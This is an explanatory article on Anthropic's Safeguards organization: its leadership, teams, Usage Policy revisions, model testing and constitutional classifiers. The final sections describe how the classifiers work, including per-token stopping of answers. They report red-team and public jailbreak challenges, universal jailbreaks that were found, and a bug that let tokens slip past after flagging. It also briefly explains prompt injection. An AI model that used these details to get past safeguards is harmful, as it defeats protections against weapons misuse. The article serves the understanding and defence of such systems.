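# Anthropic's Safeguards organization: how misuse of Claude is defined, detected and stopped

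## What the Safeguards organization does and who runs it

Safeguards is the part of Anthropic that works to keep people from using Claude, the company's family of AI models, to cause harm. Its staff write the rules for using Claude, build the automated systems that catch violations, close accounts and investigate the most serious abuse. They also build the protections that Anthropic relies on when it releases a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic makes those release decisions under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Safeguards grew out of a small team that Anthropic had in place by 2023, called trust and safety, a common name for such teams at internet companies.

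### Trust and safety when the product does the work

Trust and safety is the part of an internet company that sets and enforces rules for users. What it covers depends on what the company sells, as the earlier careers of two people who came to Anthropic illustrate. Vinay Rao led teams at Airbnb, Stripe and Google that built safety systems for a marketplace, payments, advertising and web spam, and later ran detection and analytics at YouTube, according to his Tech Policy Press contributor biography, *Vinay Rao*. At Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, Jacob Klein built the trust and safety organization, which combined threat investigations, data science, operations and product policy, according to his RSA Conference speaker biography, *Jacob Klein*.

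Reviewers on a video site or a marketplace mostly judge what users have made or done, such as a post, a listing or a payment, but a general-purpose AI model can do the harmful work itself. Someone who wants a convincing scam email, for example, can ask the model to write it. The rules therefore have to cover the model's answers as well as users' posts, and also its actions, now that Claude can run software and browse websites on a user's behalf. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic handled this problem before it launched computer use, a tool that lets Claude operate a computer. Testing showed that the tool could help people generate and distribute spam, so Anthropic built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

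A second difference is that Anthropic has to find most violations itself. People who see a public post can report it, but a conversation with Claude usually has only one human reader, the person asking for help.

A classifier is an automated system that scores how likely a request or an answer is to break a given rule. Anthropic builds its classifiers by prompting or training Claude models, and it can run several on one conversation, each for a different harm. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its protections. Red-teaming means attacking a protection to find its weaknesses. Anthropic does some of this itself and also pays outsiders who find serious jailbreaks through a bug bounty program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes the program.

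A false positive is a harmless request that a classifier flags as harmful. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had a great many of them in biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that a technology newsletter writer triggered the filter by asking "What is protein?" The model later answered the question normally. Anthropic had expected such errors. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic.

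Fable is one of five tiers of Claude model:

- Haiku is the smallest, fastest and cheapest.
- Sonnet is the middle-sized model, a compromise between cost and ability.
- Opus was the top tier until 2026, and it now also answers requests that Fable's classifiers flag.
- Fable is the most capable tier open to the general public.
- Mythos is the model on which Anthropic based Fable, and Anthropic gave the first version, in April 2026, only to selected organizations.

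Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* includes a statement by Anthropic that Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5 when no classifier is triggered. If that is right, the public model differs from the restricted one largely in the protections around it.

### The stages of the work

In August 2025, Anthropic described Safeguards' work as a sequence that starts before a model is trained and continues after its release.

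1. Policy: Safeguards writes the Usage Policy, Anthropic's published rules on what people may and may not do with Claude, and tests it with outside experts in subjects such as terrorism and child safety.
2. Influence on training: Safeguards staff discuss with the teams that fine-tune Claude how it should and shouldn't behave, and pass on harmful outputs so that those teams can correct them.
3. Testing before release: staff check whether a new model keeps to the Usage Policy, how much it could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and whether its answers show political or other bias.
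4. Real-time enforcement: classifiers and human reviewers look for violations once the model is in use, and Safeguards can steer or stop an answer, warn a user or close an account.
5. Monitoring and investigation: analysts look across many conversations and accounts for abuse that no single exchange would reveal, such as an automated influence campaign.

In practice the stages overlap. *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Safety Evaluations*, an Anthropic job advertisement online by March 2026, describes an analyst who would run tests both before and after a launch, although the job title places the role in enforcement. The August 2025 account is partly a recruitment pitch and ends with an invitation to apply for jobs. It is a good guide to how Anthropic means the system to work, but it contains no figures on how often any stage succeeds.

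### From Trust and Safety to Safeguards

Anthropic was already hiring for a Trust and Safety team in the spring of 2023. Its job posting *Trust and Safety Threat Investigator* (2023), which a professional association for the field reproduced on May 11, described a role finding new ways to detect abuse and working with engineers on "tools and levers" to stop it. Rao seems to have arrived a few months later. The only source for the date is The Org's *Vinay Rao*, an unofficial career profile, which lists him as Head of Trust and Safety from September 2023, directly after working at Google.

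The team was new at that point. Anthropic's *Data Science and Analytics, Trust and Safety* (2023), a job listing from October, offered data scientists a place among the "early members" of the trust and safety analytics team. Anthropic's *Trust and Safety Enforcement Lead* (2024), a listing from the following January, advertised a job running enforcement, including large-scale human review.

Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an undated company page from about this period, outlines how enforcement worked when the rules were still called the Acceptable Use Policy. Staff tracked which users and customers broke the rules, and violations above certain thresholds triggered automated actions or reviews. People audited the classifiers and decided the edge cases. Anthropic's 2025 account describes the same basic arrangement, but with far more automation before human review. By then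 the classifiers had to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

The change of name from "Trust and Safety" to "Safeguards" is hard to date, and Anthropic does not seem to have announced it. In September 2024, a job board still carried an Anthropic advertisement for an enforcement lead on the "Trust and Safety team". By June 2025, the company was recruiting under the new name, in Anthropic's *Safeguards Analyst, User Well-being*. The August 2026 hiring record for Anthropic's *Senior Safeguards Policy Lead, Cyber Harms* (2026) still lists the department as "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)".

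Rao led the organization under both names. Tech Policy Press lists his last role at Anthropic as Head of Safeguards and his current one as chief technology officer of ROOST, a group that builds open-source tools for safety teams. The public record is unclear on when he handed over the role.

His successor, Dave Orr, had worked on similar problems at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Orr (2025) wrote in *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, a recruiting post on an online forum, that he had joined a few weeks earlier to lead Safeguards. The post is undated, but he wrote it after May 2025, when Anthropic first switched on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, and no later than September.

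The post also shows how different the job had become from ordinary trust and safety work. Orr was looking for machine learning specialists, and described classifiers and probes that run on every exchange with Opus to suppress dangerous content and defend against jailbreaks. (A probe is a classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of its text, and takes very little compute.) Orr called this a hard modeling task because useful and risky material are hard to tell apart. In cybersecurity especially, legitimate defensive work and preparation for an attack can look almost the same, so the systems have to combine the request, the answer and what Anthropic knows about the account.

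One commenter on the post did not think this was the best use of a good engineer, arguing that misuse through Anthropic's own service is a small part of the danger from AI. The commenter said that people can also misuse models that are stolen or free to download, and that most of the misuse risk through paid services comes from other companies' models. The commenter also thought misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was a bigger threat and further from a solution.

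Orr fully endorsed work on alignment, but replied that good protections at one company put pressure on the others, and reported feeling that pressure from Anthropic while working at Google DeepMind. Another commenter thought safeguards work was valuable mainly for methods that might also apply to misalignment. Orr's argument depends on Anthropic publishing enough for competitors to copy its protections. A reader asked whether Anthropic would keep doing so and was told that it planned to.

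Orr still appears to lead Safeguards. In September 2026, Orr's profile on the same forum carried the title "Anthropic Safeguards lead". People forget to update such profiles, so this is decent but not conclusive evidence, though nothing public points to a successor. When Mrinank Sharma resigned earlier in 2026, a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*, gave him Orr's title. Sharma headed the Safeguards Research Team, as the article itself makes clear.

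No public source names the executive to whom the Safeguards lead reports. Anthropic's hiring records list Safeguards as a department with no parent department, which might mean that it stands on its own in the company, or might only reflect how recruiters set up their software. Safeguards can slow a product down or make it more annoying to use, so knowing whether its lead reports to a product executive would tell outsiders something about who wins disagreements over these effects.

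### The teams inside Safeguards

Anthropic has not published a chart of Safeguards either, so job advertisements are the best evidence of how it divides the work. An advertisement is good evidence of what role Anthropic wanted at the time, what it was willing to pay, and which other teams it expected the new hire to work with. It shows almost nothing else reliably, because Anthropic may never have filled the post or may have reorganized the team a month later. It also doesn't show how many people already do the job. Many of the older advertisements survive only as copies on other sites, which show when an opening was online but not always when it was first posted.

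Anthropic listed its *Product Manager, Safeguards* job under product management, although the person hired would design and deploy Safeguards systems. Some people who do Safeguards work may therefore formally belong to other departments.

The clearest division is between the people who write policy and the people who enforce it. It goes back at least to 2024, when Anthropic was seeking an enforcement lead who would sit on a Policy Enforcement team and work closely with a separate Product Policy team.

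The policy side divides its work by type of harm. It already did so in spring 2024, when Anthropic wanted one manager for child safety and psychological harm (*Policy Design Manager, Child Safety and Emotional and Psychological Harm*) and another whose team would cover sensitive industries such as healthcare and finance (*Trust and Safety Responsible Deployment Policy Lead*). By late August 2026 there was enough of this work to need a manager of managers. Anthropic's *Head of Policy Design, Societal Harms* describes a role overseeing teams for radicalization, child safety, user well-being, harmful manipulation and election integrity, with a salary of $330,000 to $395,000.

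Ryn Linthicum runs user well-being policy, which covers child safety, mental health, human trafficking and adult content, and previously led mental health policy at TikTok, according to ASU+GSV Summit's *Ryn Linthicum*, a conference biography. In August 2026, Anthropic sought a cyber policy lead who would be based in Washington, decide the terms on which customers get access to Claude's most sensitive hacking-related abilities, and be the company's main policy contact with government. Anthropic preferred candidates who held a security clearance or could get one.

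Enforcement is organized similarly. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Integrity & Authenticity* (2026), first published on July 10, advertises a job dealing with influence operations, election manipulation and the surveillance of individuals. The analyst would review flagged content, design automated enforcement, and tell the policy design team where real cases had exposed gaps in the rules. Anthropic warned applicants about disturbing material and weekend work around major elections. A few days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* on similar openings for radiological and nuclear harms, chemicals and explosives, and financial fraud. Anthropic wanted subject expertise for these jobs more than programming skill.

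The evidence is thinner for two other kinds of work, which are handling account abuse, such as fraudulent accounts, and overseeing the model's own behavior. Anthropic mentions defenses against account abuse but does not name a team that runs them. Responsibility for the model's behavior looks shared. The evaluations analyst would flag unexpected changes in how a new model behaves, while the head of policy design would work with what Anthropic calls the alignment training team, which "owns Claude's character". In the advertisement, that team is a partner of Safeguards and apparently not part of it.

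The engineers who build the classifiers are even harder to count. *Redeploying Fable 5* says that Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its protections in the month before the model's launch by moving staff from other teams, but it doesn't give the starting number. This suggests that the boundary between Safeguards and other teams is fairly loose, at least close to a launch.

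Klein, who heads the threat intelligence team, speaks publicly about its work. According to RSA Conference, the team detects and investigates real misuse of Claude, uses the findings to build new protections, and red-teams Anthropic's own defenses to find ways around them. Before joining Coinbase, Klein worked on threat intelligence at Google, where he designed the company's approach to countering violent extremism. In May 2023, when Anthropic had few other trust and safety roles to advertise, it was trying to hire an investigator to do much the same work as this team.

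## How the Usage Policy is written and tested on models

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) contains Safeguards' rules for using Claude. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, and has three parts: prohibitions that apply to everyone, extra requirements for uses that could seriously harm an individual, and guidelines for particular products, such as chatbots and services for children.

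### Whom the policy binds

Anthropic's Usage Policy applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products. That includes people who use the Claude app, developers and businesses that build on Claude, customers who access it through a cloud provider or reseller, and end users of other companies' products built on Claude.

People in the last group may not know that the policy applies to them. Anthropic requires every chatbot that talks to the public to disclose that it is an AI, but the disclosure doesn't have to name Claude or Anthropic. Someone asking a bank's chatbot about a mortgage could therefore break the rules of a company they have never heard of. In practice, Anthropic has more of a hold over the bank, because it can limit or end the bank's access to Claude. Developers are also responsible for what their agents do. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself,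 using tools such as a web browser.)

The policy doesn't exclude any industry as such. An arms manufacturer could presumably use Claude to run its payroll, but not to design a missile. Anthropic may agree to different terms with some government customers if it judges the contract's restrictions and safeguards adequate.

The US Department of Defense had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk by February 27, 2026, after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks changes to companies' policies. The designation can restrict federal contracting. Both restrictions are narrower than the current Usage Policy, which bans weapons development in general. Safeguards writes the policy, but its role in the dispute, if any, is unclear.

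### What the policy prohibits

The universal prohibitions fill 15 sections, which fall into roughly these groups:

- Violence and physical danger: developing weapons, disrupting critical infrastructure such as power grids, and inciting violence or hatred.
- Computer crime and fraud: breaking into systems without authorization, and running scams, phishing or spam.
- Harm to particular people: exploiting children, violating privacy, and cruel or psychologically harmful conduct such as promoting self-harm.
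- Deceiving the public: spreading disinformation, running deceptive campaigns and undermining elections.
- Surveillance and policing: tracking people without their consent, censoring for governments, and suggesting decisions in criminal justice.
- Abuse of Anthropic's service: jailbreaking Claude, evading a ban, or using Claude's outputs to train another model without permission.
- Illegal activity of any kind, and sexually explicit content.

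Many of these rules depend on facts that Claude can't see. For example, Anthropic bans people from looking for vulnerabilities in a computer system without the owner's authorization, but allows the same work on their own systems or as part of an authorized bug bounty program. Customers can apply for less restrictive protections through Anthropic's verification programs in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic also states in the policy that a blocked answer doesn't by itself mean the user broke a rule.

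Under the Usage Policy, police and prosecutors can't use Claude to suggest whom to investigate, arrest or charge, even if an officer reviews every suggestion, but they can use it for legal research. Child sexual abuse is the only subject on which Anthropic commits in the policy to report what it finds to the authorities.

### Extra requirements for high-risk uses

Anthropic allows some sensitive uses of Claude only under human supervision, in 11 areas: legal advice, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and decisions on legal status or civil disputes. If someone uses Claude to advise or decide about a particular person in one of these areas, a qualified human with the authority to change the output has to review it first. The person affected also has to know that AI was involved.

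The review requirement doesn't cover general information, so a health website can use Claude to explain how insulin works. But if the site uses Claude to tell a particular patient to change their dose, someone with the right training has to check the advice. That reviewer needs a license if the law requires one for giving that kind of advice. It is less clear what applies to people who ask Claude about their own symptoms. Anthropic seems to have written the requirements mainly for organizations that advise others.

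Claude can make some decisions in a person's favor without human review. For example, where the law allows, an insurer can let Claude approve and pay a claim automatically, but a human has to review any denial or reduced payment. This makes sense because the loss from a mistaken approval falls mostly on the insurer, not on the customer as it would with a mistaken denial.

The November 2026 version added requirements for machines. They apply when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval and could hurt someone:

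- by moving through a space where people may be present, as a vehicle or drone does
- by applying force, as a press or a robot arm does
- by controlling dangerous energy or materials
- by acting on the human body, for example by giving a drug
- by controlling safety systems such as fire suppression or emergency shutoffs
- by running an industrial process in which a fault could cause injury

Someone qualified has to supervise the machine and be able to shut it down whenever necessary. If the machine loses its connection to Anthropic, it has to halt or stay in a condition where it can't hurt anyone. The equipment or a separate controller must enforce any limits on speed, force or temperature, so that neither a mistake by Claude nor a malicious instruction slipped into its input can push the machine past them. Household devices are exempt if the worst they could cause is discomfort or inconvenience.

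Anthropic depends heavily on its customers to follow these requirements. It might see a request to rank ten job applicants, but it usually can't see whether a recruiter thought about the ranking before rejecting nine of them.

### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic revises the policy about once a year. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists five versions. The first took effect in September 2023, two more followed in June 2024, and the latest two took effect on September 15, 2025 and November 12, 2026.

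Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained the September 2025 changes. Claude had become much better at working as an agent, which also made it more useful for malware and cyberattacks, so Anthropic added a section on attacks against computers, networks and infrastructure. Earlier versions of the policy had banned all lobbying and campaign content. Users said this got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing, so Anthropic narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. It also limited the requirements for high-risk uses to cases where consumers see Claude's output, and rewrote the law enforcement rules in what it called clearer language, without changing what they allow.

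The announcement did not mention one change. The old policy banned weapons in general terms, while the new one names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and high-yield explosives, according to a comparison in *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*. Few people would object to that rule, but the omission suggests that anyone who reads only Anthropic's summaries will miss some policy changes.

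Anthropic announced the next revision on October 8, 2026, in its *2026 Usage Policy update*. By then Claude was doing longer and more independent work, and the company had seen new patterns of misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. Anthropic described most of the changes as clarifications, but the old and new wording that Rijo compared differ in substance on several points.

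| Subject | From September 15, 2025 | From November 12, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When Anthropic may act against a user | If it learns of a violation | If it suspects a violation |
| What it may do | Throttle, suspend or terminate access | The same, or warn the user or limit access |
| Universal prohibitions | 14 sections | 15 sections |
| High-risk uses | Seven broad categories | 11 areas, plus six kinds of physical action |
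| Personalized targeting of voters | Specific ban | No specific ban |
| Automatically generated content for publication | High-risk use, with human review and disclosure | Not on the high-risk list |
| Sustained cruelty toward models | No specific rule | Specific ban |

The new enforcement wording probably matters most to ordinary users. Anthropic may always have acted on strong suspicion, since a classifier's score is never proof. But a user who loses access now has weaker grounds to complain that Anthropic hadn't established a violation.

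The scope of the high-risk requirements has changed too. In 2025, Anthropic exempted business-to-business uses. The current text has no such general exemption, and whether the requirements apply depends on whether Claude's output advises or decides about a specific individual. They clearly cover a company that uses Claude internally to screen applicants or evaluate its own workers.

The 2026 revision continues in the same direction on politics as the 2025 one. A campaign can now use Claude to write different messages for different voters, as long as it doesn't deceive or intimidate them. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) lists election targeting among the rules that the update tightened, but the current text has no specific rule against such targeting. Campaigns might still violate the surveillance rules if they build voter profiles by monitoring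 people's online activity without consent.

Anthropic has meanwhile made its rules on deception more specific. It had found state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The old policy already banned this, but the rules were scattered across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section on deceptive campaigns brings them together and applies to commercial as well as political campaigns. It covers fake reviews, hidden sponsorship, and networks of websites that pose as independent sources to influence the answers of search engines and AI systems.

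It is hard to say how often people break the election rules. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of US conversations in the Claude app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% of conversations broke the election rules. That is at most five conversations in a sample of this size, too few for a confident estimate. The true share could also be higher, because a covert campaign can consist of messages that look harmless one at a time.

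### The ban on cruelty toward Claude

The change that drew the most attention was a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward Anthropic's models. It applies only in extreme cases, where a user is repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*. Goa quotes Anthropic's exemptions, which include common kinds of frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and testing or research. Users may still swear at Claude when it breaks a program or ask it to write a torture scene.

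The main way to enforce the rule is for Claude to end the conversation. Anthropic first gave this ability to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in August 2025, as part of what it called exploratory work on model welfare, the question of whether AI models have interests that people should care about. Claude was meant to use it only as a last resort, after repeatedly refusing or trying to redirect the conversation, and isn't supposed to use it if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or others.

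Sood (2026) points out in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning users for cruelty. But the general enforcement clause applies to every prohibition, so Anthropic could presumably suspend someone who was repeatedly cruel. Goa notes that the company has published no figures on how often Claude ends conversations. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the new rule has changed anything.

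### How Safeguards decides what to restrict

Anthropic explained in August 2025 that Safeguards uses two main tools to develop the policy. One is the Unified Harm Framework, which staff use to think through what a misuse of Claude could do. They consider five types of harm: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to individual autonomy. They also consider how likely the misuse is and how large its scale could be.

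Someone who considered only physical injury would miss most of the harm in secret tracking, an example that isn't Anthropic's own. A stalker who uses Claude to follow someone's movements threatens that person's physical safety and peace of mind, and may make them afraid to go where they like. If a government does the same to millions of people, the harm to each of them might be smaller, but the damage extends to society.

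The framework doesn't determine how much weight each harm should get. Anthropic calls it a structured lens and says it isn't a formal grading system, so two careful people could apply it to the same case and disagree. The company's account includes no example of a rule that the framework changed, which makes its influence hard to judge. The framework may affect enforcement more than the list of prohibitions. The policy bans both designing nuclear weapons and passing off AI-assisted work as one's own, but Anthropic surely doesn't put the same effort into catching both.

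In policy vulnerability testing, outside experts on subjects such as radicalization or mental health first help Safeguards identify what could go wrong. The experts and Anthropic staff then give Claude difficult prompts about those risks and compare its answers with the policy. Safeguards uses the findings to change its rules, the model's training or the systems that detect misuse. In July 2026, Anthropic still listed the method in its Transparency Hub, a public overview of its safety practices.

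The best-documented example comes from the 2024 US election, when Safeguards worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization that studies extremism and disinformation, to find out when Claude might give outdated information. A language model learns from text written before a certain date, so it can miss later changes, such as a new voter registration deadline. A voter who relied on the old date might lose the chance to vote, even though nobody had misused Claude.

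To help people like this voter, Anthropic added a banner to the Claude app that pointed anyone looking for election information to authoritative sources such as TurboVote, a voter information service. A stricter Usage Policy or blocking malicious requests wouldn't have helped. The banner was a simple fix, and it didn't depend on Claude detecting that its information was out of date. Anthropic's account omits how often Claude had been wrong and how many people followed the link.

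Anthropic chooses its partners and decides what to do about their findings, so policy vulnerability testing is closer to expert consulting than to an independent audit.

### Testing a model before release

The tests of whether a new model follows the Usage Policy are separate from those of dangerous capabilities, and use three kinds of scenario:

1. Clear violations, such as a direct request for content that exploits children, check whether the model declines when it obviously should.
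2. Ambiguous requests are ones that could come from someone with a good reason or a bad one. A question about overdoses, for example, could come from a nurse or from a person in crisis.
3. Long conversations test whether the model keeps to the rules over many turns, since a user can work toward a harmful answer through steps that each look innocent.

Claude models grade the answers, and people review the grading. Automated grading allows far more tests than human graders could handle, but a Claude model might share the blind spots of the model it is grading. Human review should catch some of the resulting errors, though Anthropic's account of the method gives no figures on how often reviewers disagree with the automated grades.

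Anthropic also tests whether models refuse harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would do perfectly on tests of harmful requests and still be useless.

Staff run separate tests for bias. They give the model prompts from opposing political viewpoints and compare the answers for accuracy, thoroughness and consistency. They also check whether mentioning someone's gender, race or religion changes what Claude says about jobs or healthcare. In an election safeguards update earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 on one evaluation, and published the method and dataset so outsiders can repeat it. Anthropic was also working with The Future of Free Speech, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Collective Intelligence Project on a broader review of how its models handle free expression.

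### What recent tests found

Anthropic publishes its test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, the model performed about as well overall as its predecessor, Opus 5. It rarely refused harmless requests. It was slightly worse than Opus 5 at handling single harmful requests, mainly ones about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. The two models had similar results on child safety and mental health.

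In longer conversations, the new model got somewhat worse at following the rules on surveillance and influence operations just as those rules were becoming more detailed. When Anthropic announced the revised policy about two weeks later, it reported new patterns of misuse in areas including these two.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, without the protections added in normal use. Of the models compared, it helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks, but it also refused malicious requests least often. These results may well have the same cause, since a model that accepts ambiguous requests from security researchers will sometimes accept them from attackers. Anthropic therefore relies on other protections to block some of the harmful requests that the model would not refuse by itself.

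Earlier models in 2026 had uneven results too. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, but that its answers in long conversations tended to be longer and more detailed than the company wanted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes their results as mixed compared with Mythos 5. More capable models are evidently not always better at following the policy, so Anthropic has to repeat the tests for every release. It has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Their system card has its own section on safeguards and harmlessness, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

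Anthropic sometimes builds new protections before a launch because of what it finds in testing. When it found that its computer use tool could help spammers, for example, it added protections that included switching off the tool for suspicious accounts. This is milder than a ban, because the user can still talk to Claude. Anthropic also added protections against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to make the model act against its user's wishes. Punishing the account would make no sense in these cases, because the user is the victim.

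### How the policy reaches Claude's training

Safeguards talks with the teams that fine-tune Claude, including the one responsible for its character, and helps them decide which traits to build in. Fine-tuning is the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves. The aim is for Claude to recognize harmful requests itself, such as an attempt to write malicious code, and to discuss sensitive topics with care.

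When testing or monitoring reveals harmful answers, Safeguards and the fine-tuning teams can respond in two main ways. They can update a reward model, which scores Claude's answers during training, so that Claude learns to give different ones. They can also change the system prompt, a set of instructions that a deployed model receives before the user's first message. Changing the system prompt is much faster because it requires no further training, but it doesn't alter the underlying model.

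Rules alone aren't enough for subjects like self-harm. The Usage Policy bans promoting suicide or asking for methods, but many people who bring up the subject need support. Anthropic works with ThroughLine, which specializes in online crisis support, to understand when and how a model should respond. Safeguards passes this advice to the training team, so that Claude neither refuses to talk about self-harm nor misreads what the person wants.

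These lessons don't always carry over from one model to the next. Before releasing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier ones and had room to improve in some areas of child safety. The company largely dealt with these problems by updating the system prompt in its Claude app. Developers who build on Claude write their own system prompts, so the fix wouldn't automatically have reached people using their products.

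## How the classifiers that block dangerous requests work

Claude's training makes it refuse most requests for help with weapons, but people keep finding jailbreaks that get past it. For the most dangerous subjects, Anthropic therefore also runs separate classifiers that can block a request or cut off Claude's answer. The best-documented ones are constitutional classifiers, which Anthropic trains on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic described the first generation in early 2025 and a second, which needs much less compute, in January 2026.

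Anthropic designed both mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that work on the vast majority of forbidden questions in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains this choice by considering a novice trying to make a chemical or biological weapon. The process takes many steps, and the novice can't tell whether the instructions for any of them are right, so one lucky answer is of limited use. A method that reliably gets detailed answers to almost every question is much more dangerous because it effectively removes the model's protections.

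### A written constitution and synthetic examples

Each classifier starts from a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary English that sorts content into harmless and harmful categories. For example, the constitution for chemical weapons classes explaining high-school chemistry as harmless and purifying restricted chemicals as harmful. The harmless categories matter because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry would probably learn to flag chemistry in general.

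Anthropic's researchers then turned the constitution into training data:

1. A language model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, wrote requests in every category, along with harmless and harmful answers to them.
2. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
3. The researchers multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
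4. A model that had descriptions of known jailbreaks to work from invented new ones, including attacks spread over long conversations.
5. The researchers added harmless material from outside contractors, so they didn't need users' conversations for this.

With this method, Anthropic can train a classifier against a danger before anyone has attempted it, which is useful because real conversations about making nerve agents, for example, are presumably rare. Anthropic can also change the rules and retrain the classifier fairly easily. It did this in August 2026 with Fable 5's biology classifier, which had been flagging too many harmless questions.

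### Stopping an answer midway

The first generation used two classifiers, both fine-tuned Claude models. An input classifier checked the user's request, and an output classifier checked Claude's answer.

The output classifier's task was harder because Claude's answers appear on the screen as it writes them. A check at the end would come too late, and holding back every answer until it was complete would make Claude feel slow. Sharma and colleagues instead had the classifier score the answer after every token. The score estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, based only on the part written so far. The system stops the answer as soon as a score passes a set threshold.

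Training a classifier to score every token is difficult because each training example has only one label, harmful or harmless, for the whole answer. The researchers penalized the classifier at every token for the gap between its score and that label. As training went on, they gradually replaced the current token's score with the highest score so far in the answer. This matches how the classifier is used, since a lower score later can't restart an answer the system has already stopped.

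### How the first generation performed

The published results cover two versions of the first generation. People attacked a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was far too much for a commercial product. The low refusal rates that Anthropic usually quotes come from a later version.

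To test the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a bug bounty company, and about 183 actively participated. They received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got Claude to answer them. An automated grader counted an answer as a success if it scored at least half as well as an unprotected model's answer. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The more cautious figure of "over 3,000 hours" comes from the bottom of that range.

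None of the 113 reports participants submitted answered all ten questions, and only nine answered more than six. When the researchers required answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, no report answered more than five. These figures probably overstate the harm, since some of the highest-scoring reports earned points from the grader with very long answers that weren't especially useful.

One report seemed to show a complete break of the system, but the cause was a programming error. The software kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Attackers can exploit an error like this even when the classifier works correctly.

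The later version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of harmless content and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic tested it on about 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, reports that 86% of the attempts succeeded against Claude without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

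The 0.38% figure is uncertain because it represents only 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. It also applies only to chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the prototype's broader constitution, the false positive rate was about 1.74% of production traffic.

The researchers also tested how much each protection contributed, and on a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, the classifiers did far more than Claude's own safety training. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with normal safety training. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because participants had reworded many questions so heavily that even a model with no safety training wouldn't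 have given the forbidden information.

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to jailbreak a version of the classifiers that covered chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

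This demonstration was easier to beat than a real product would be. A grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also didn't change the classifiers during the week, although with a real product it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and retrain the classifiers. Still, participants found a universal jailbreak within a week once more people were looking, so a failure to find one is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough.

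The software developer Simon Willison criticized the test for a different reason. He was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues have a partial answer. They assume that at each step of a long process, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer and otherwise gets only partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers to all the steps of a ten-step process is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But this treats the steps as independent and equally difficult, and the researchers call the model illustrative. A real attacker could retry a failed step with another jailbreak or look it up in a textbook.

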